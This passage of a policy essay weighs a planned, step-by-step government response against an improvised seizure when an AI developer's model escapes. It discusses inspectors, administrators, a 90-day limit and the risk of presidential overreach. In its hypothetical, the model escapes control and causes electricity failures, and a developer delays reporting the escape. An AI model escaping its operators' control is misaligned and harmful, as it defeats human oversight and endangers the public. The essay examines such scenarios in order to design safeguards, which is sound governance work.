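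The work done under the ladder in the first three days is still useful after the override on day three. The inspectors have met the engineers and read the test reports, and they know where the company stores its weights. The administrators come from a group that has practiced running a data center without shutting down its customers' services. In the improvised version, officials have to find such people during the crisis, and may have to rely on managers they have just removed.

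These advantages depend on whether Congress paid for the staff and whether the developer reported honestly. If the developer expected the president to override the ladder, it might have waited until day two to report the escape, and the response would then begin in confusion in both versions.

The ladder would also make it easier to establish who did what. The record would show that the duty officer received the report, the inspectors wrote that they had not found an imminent risk of mass deaths, and the president acted anyway. The developer could then challenge the president's departure from the agreed rules in court. In an improvised seizure, the two sides would argue over whether a 1950 law covers AI models, and several departments could blame one another for the delay.

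The end date is less secure. A president who has ignored one condition may ignore another, but keeping the administrators in place on day 94 would be a second breach, and by then the country would probably be calmer and have three months of evidence. The president might also have cited the Defense Production Act from the start to avoid the ladder's deadline. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that ends federal management of an AI developer after 90 days unless Congress votes to continue it, whichever law officials cite.

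Preparation is also risky, because trained administrators and a list of where the weights are stored would help a president who wanted to seize a developer for bad reasons. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the inspectors and administrators in separate agencies and letting the inspectors report directly to a congressional committee.

Suppose instead that on day three the president orders the inspectors to leave and lets the company keep running the model, because the armed forces rely on it. The 90-day limit doesn't help, since there is no state control to end. But the inspectors have already recorded their findings, and the official who sends them home has to sign a statement of reasons. In the improvised version, there may be no inspectors, and the public may not learn that a model escaped until the electricity fails.
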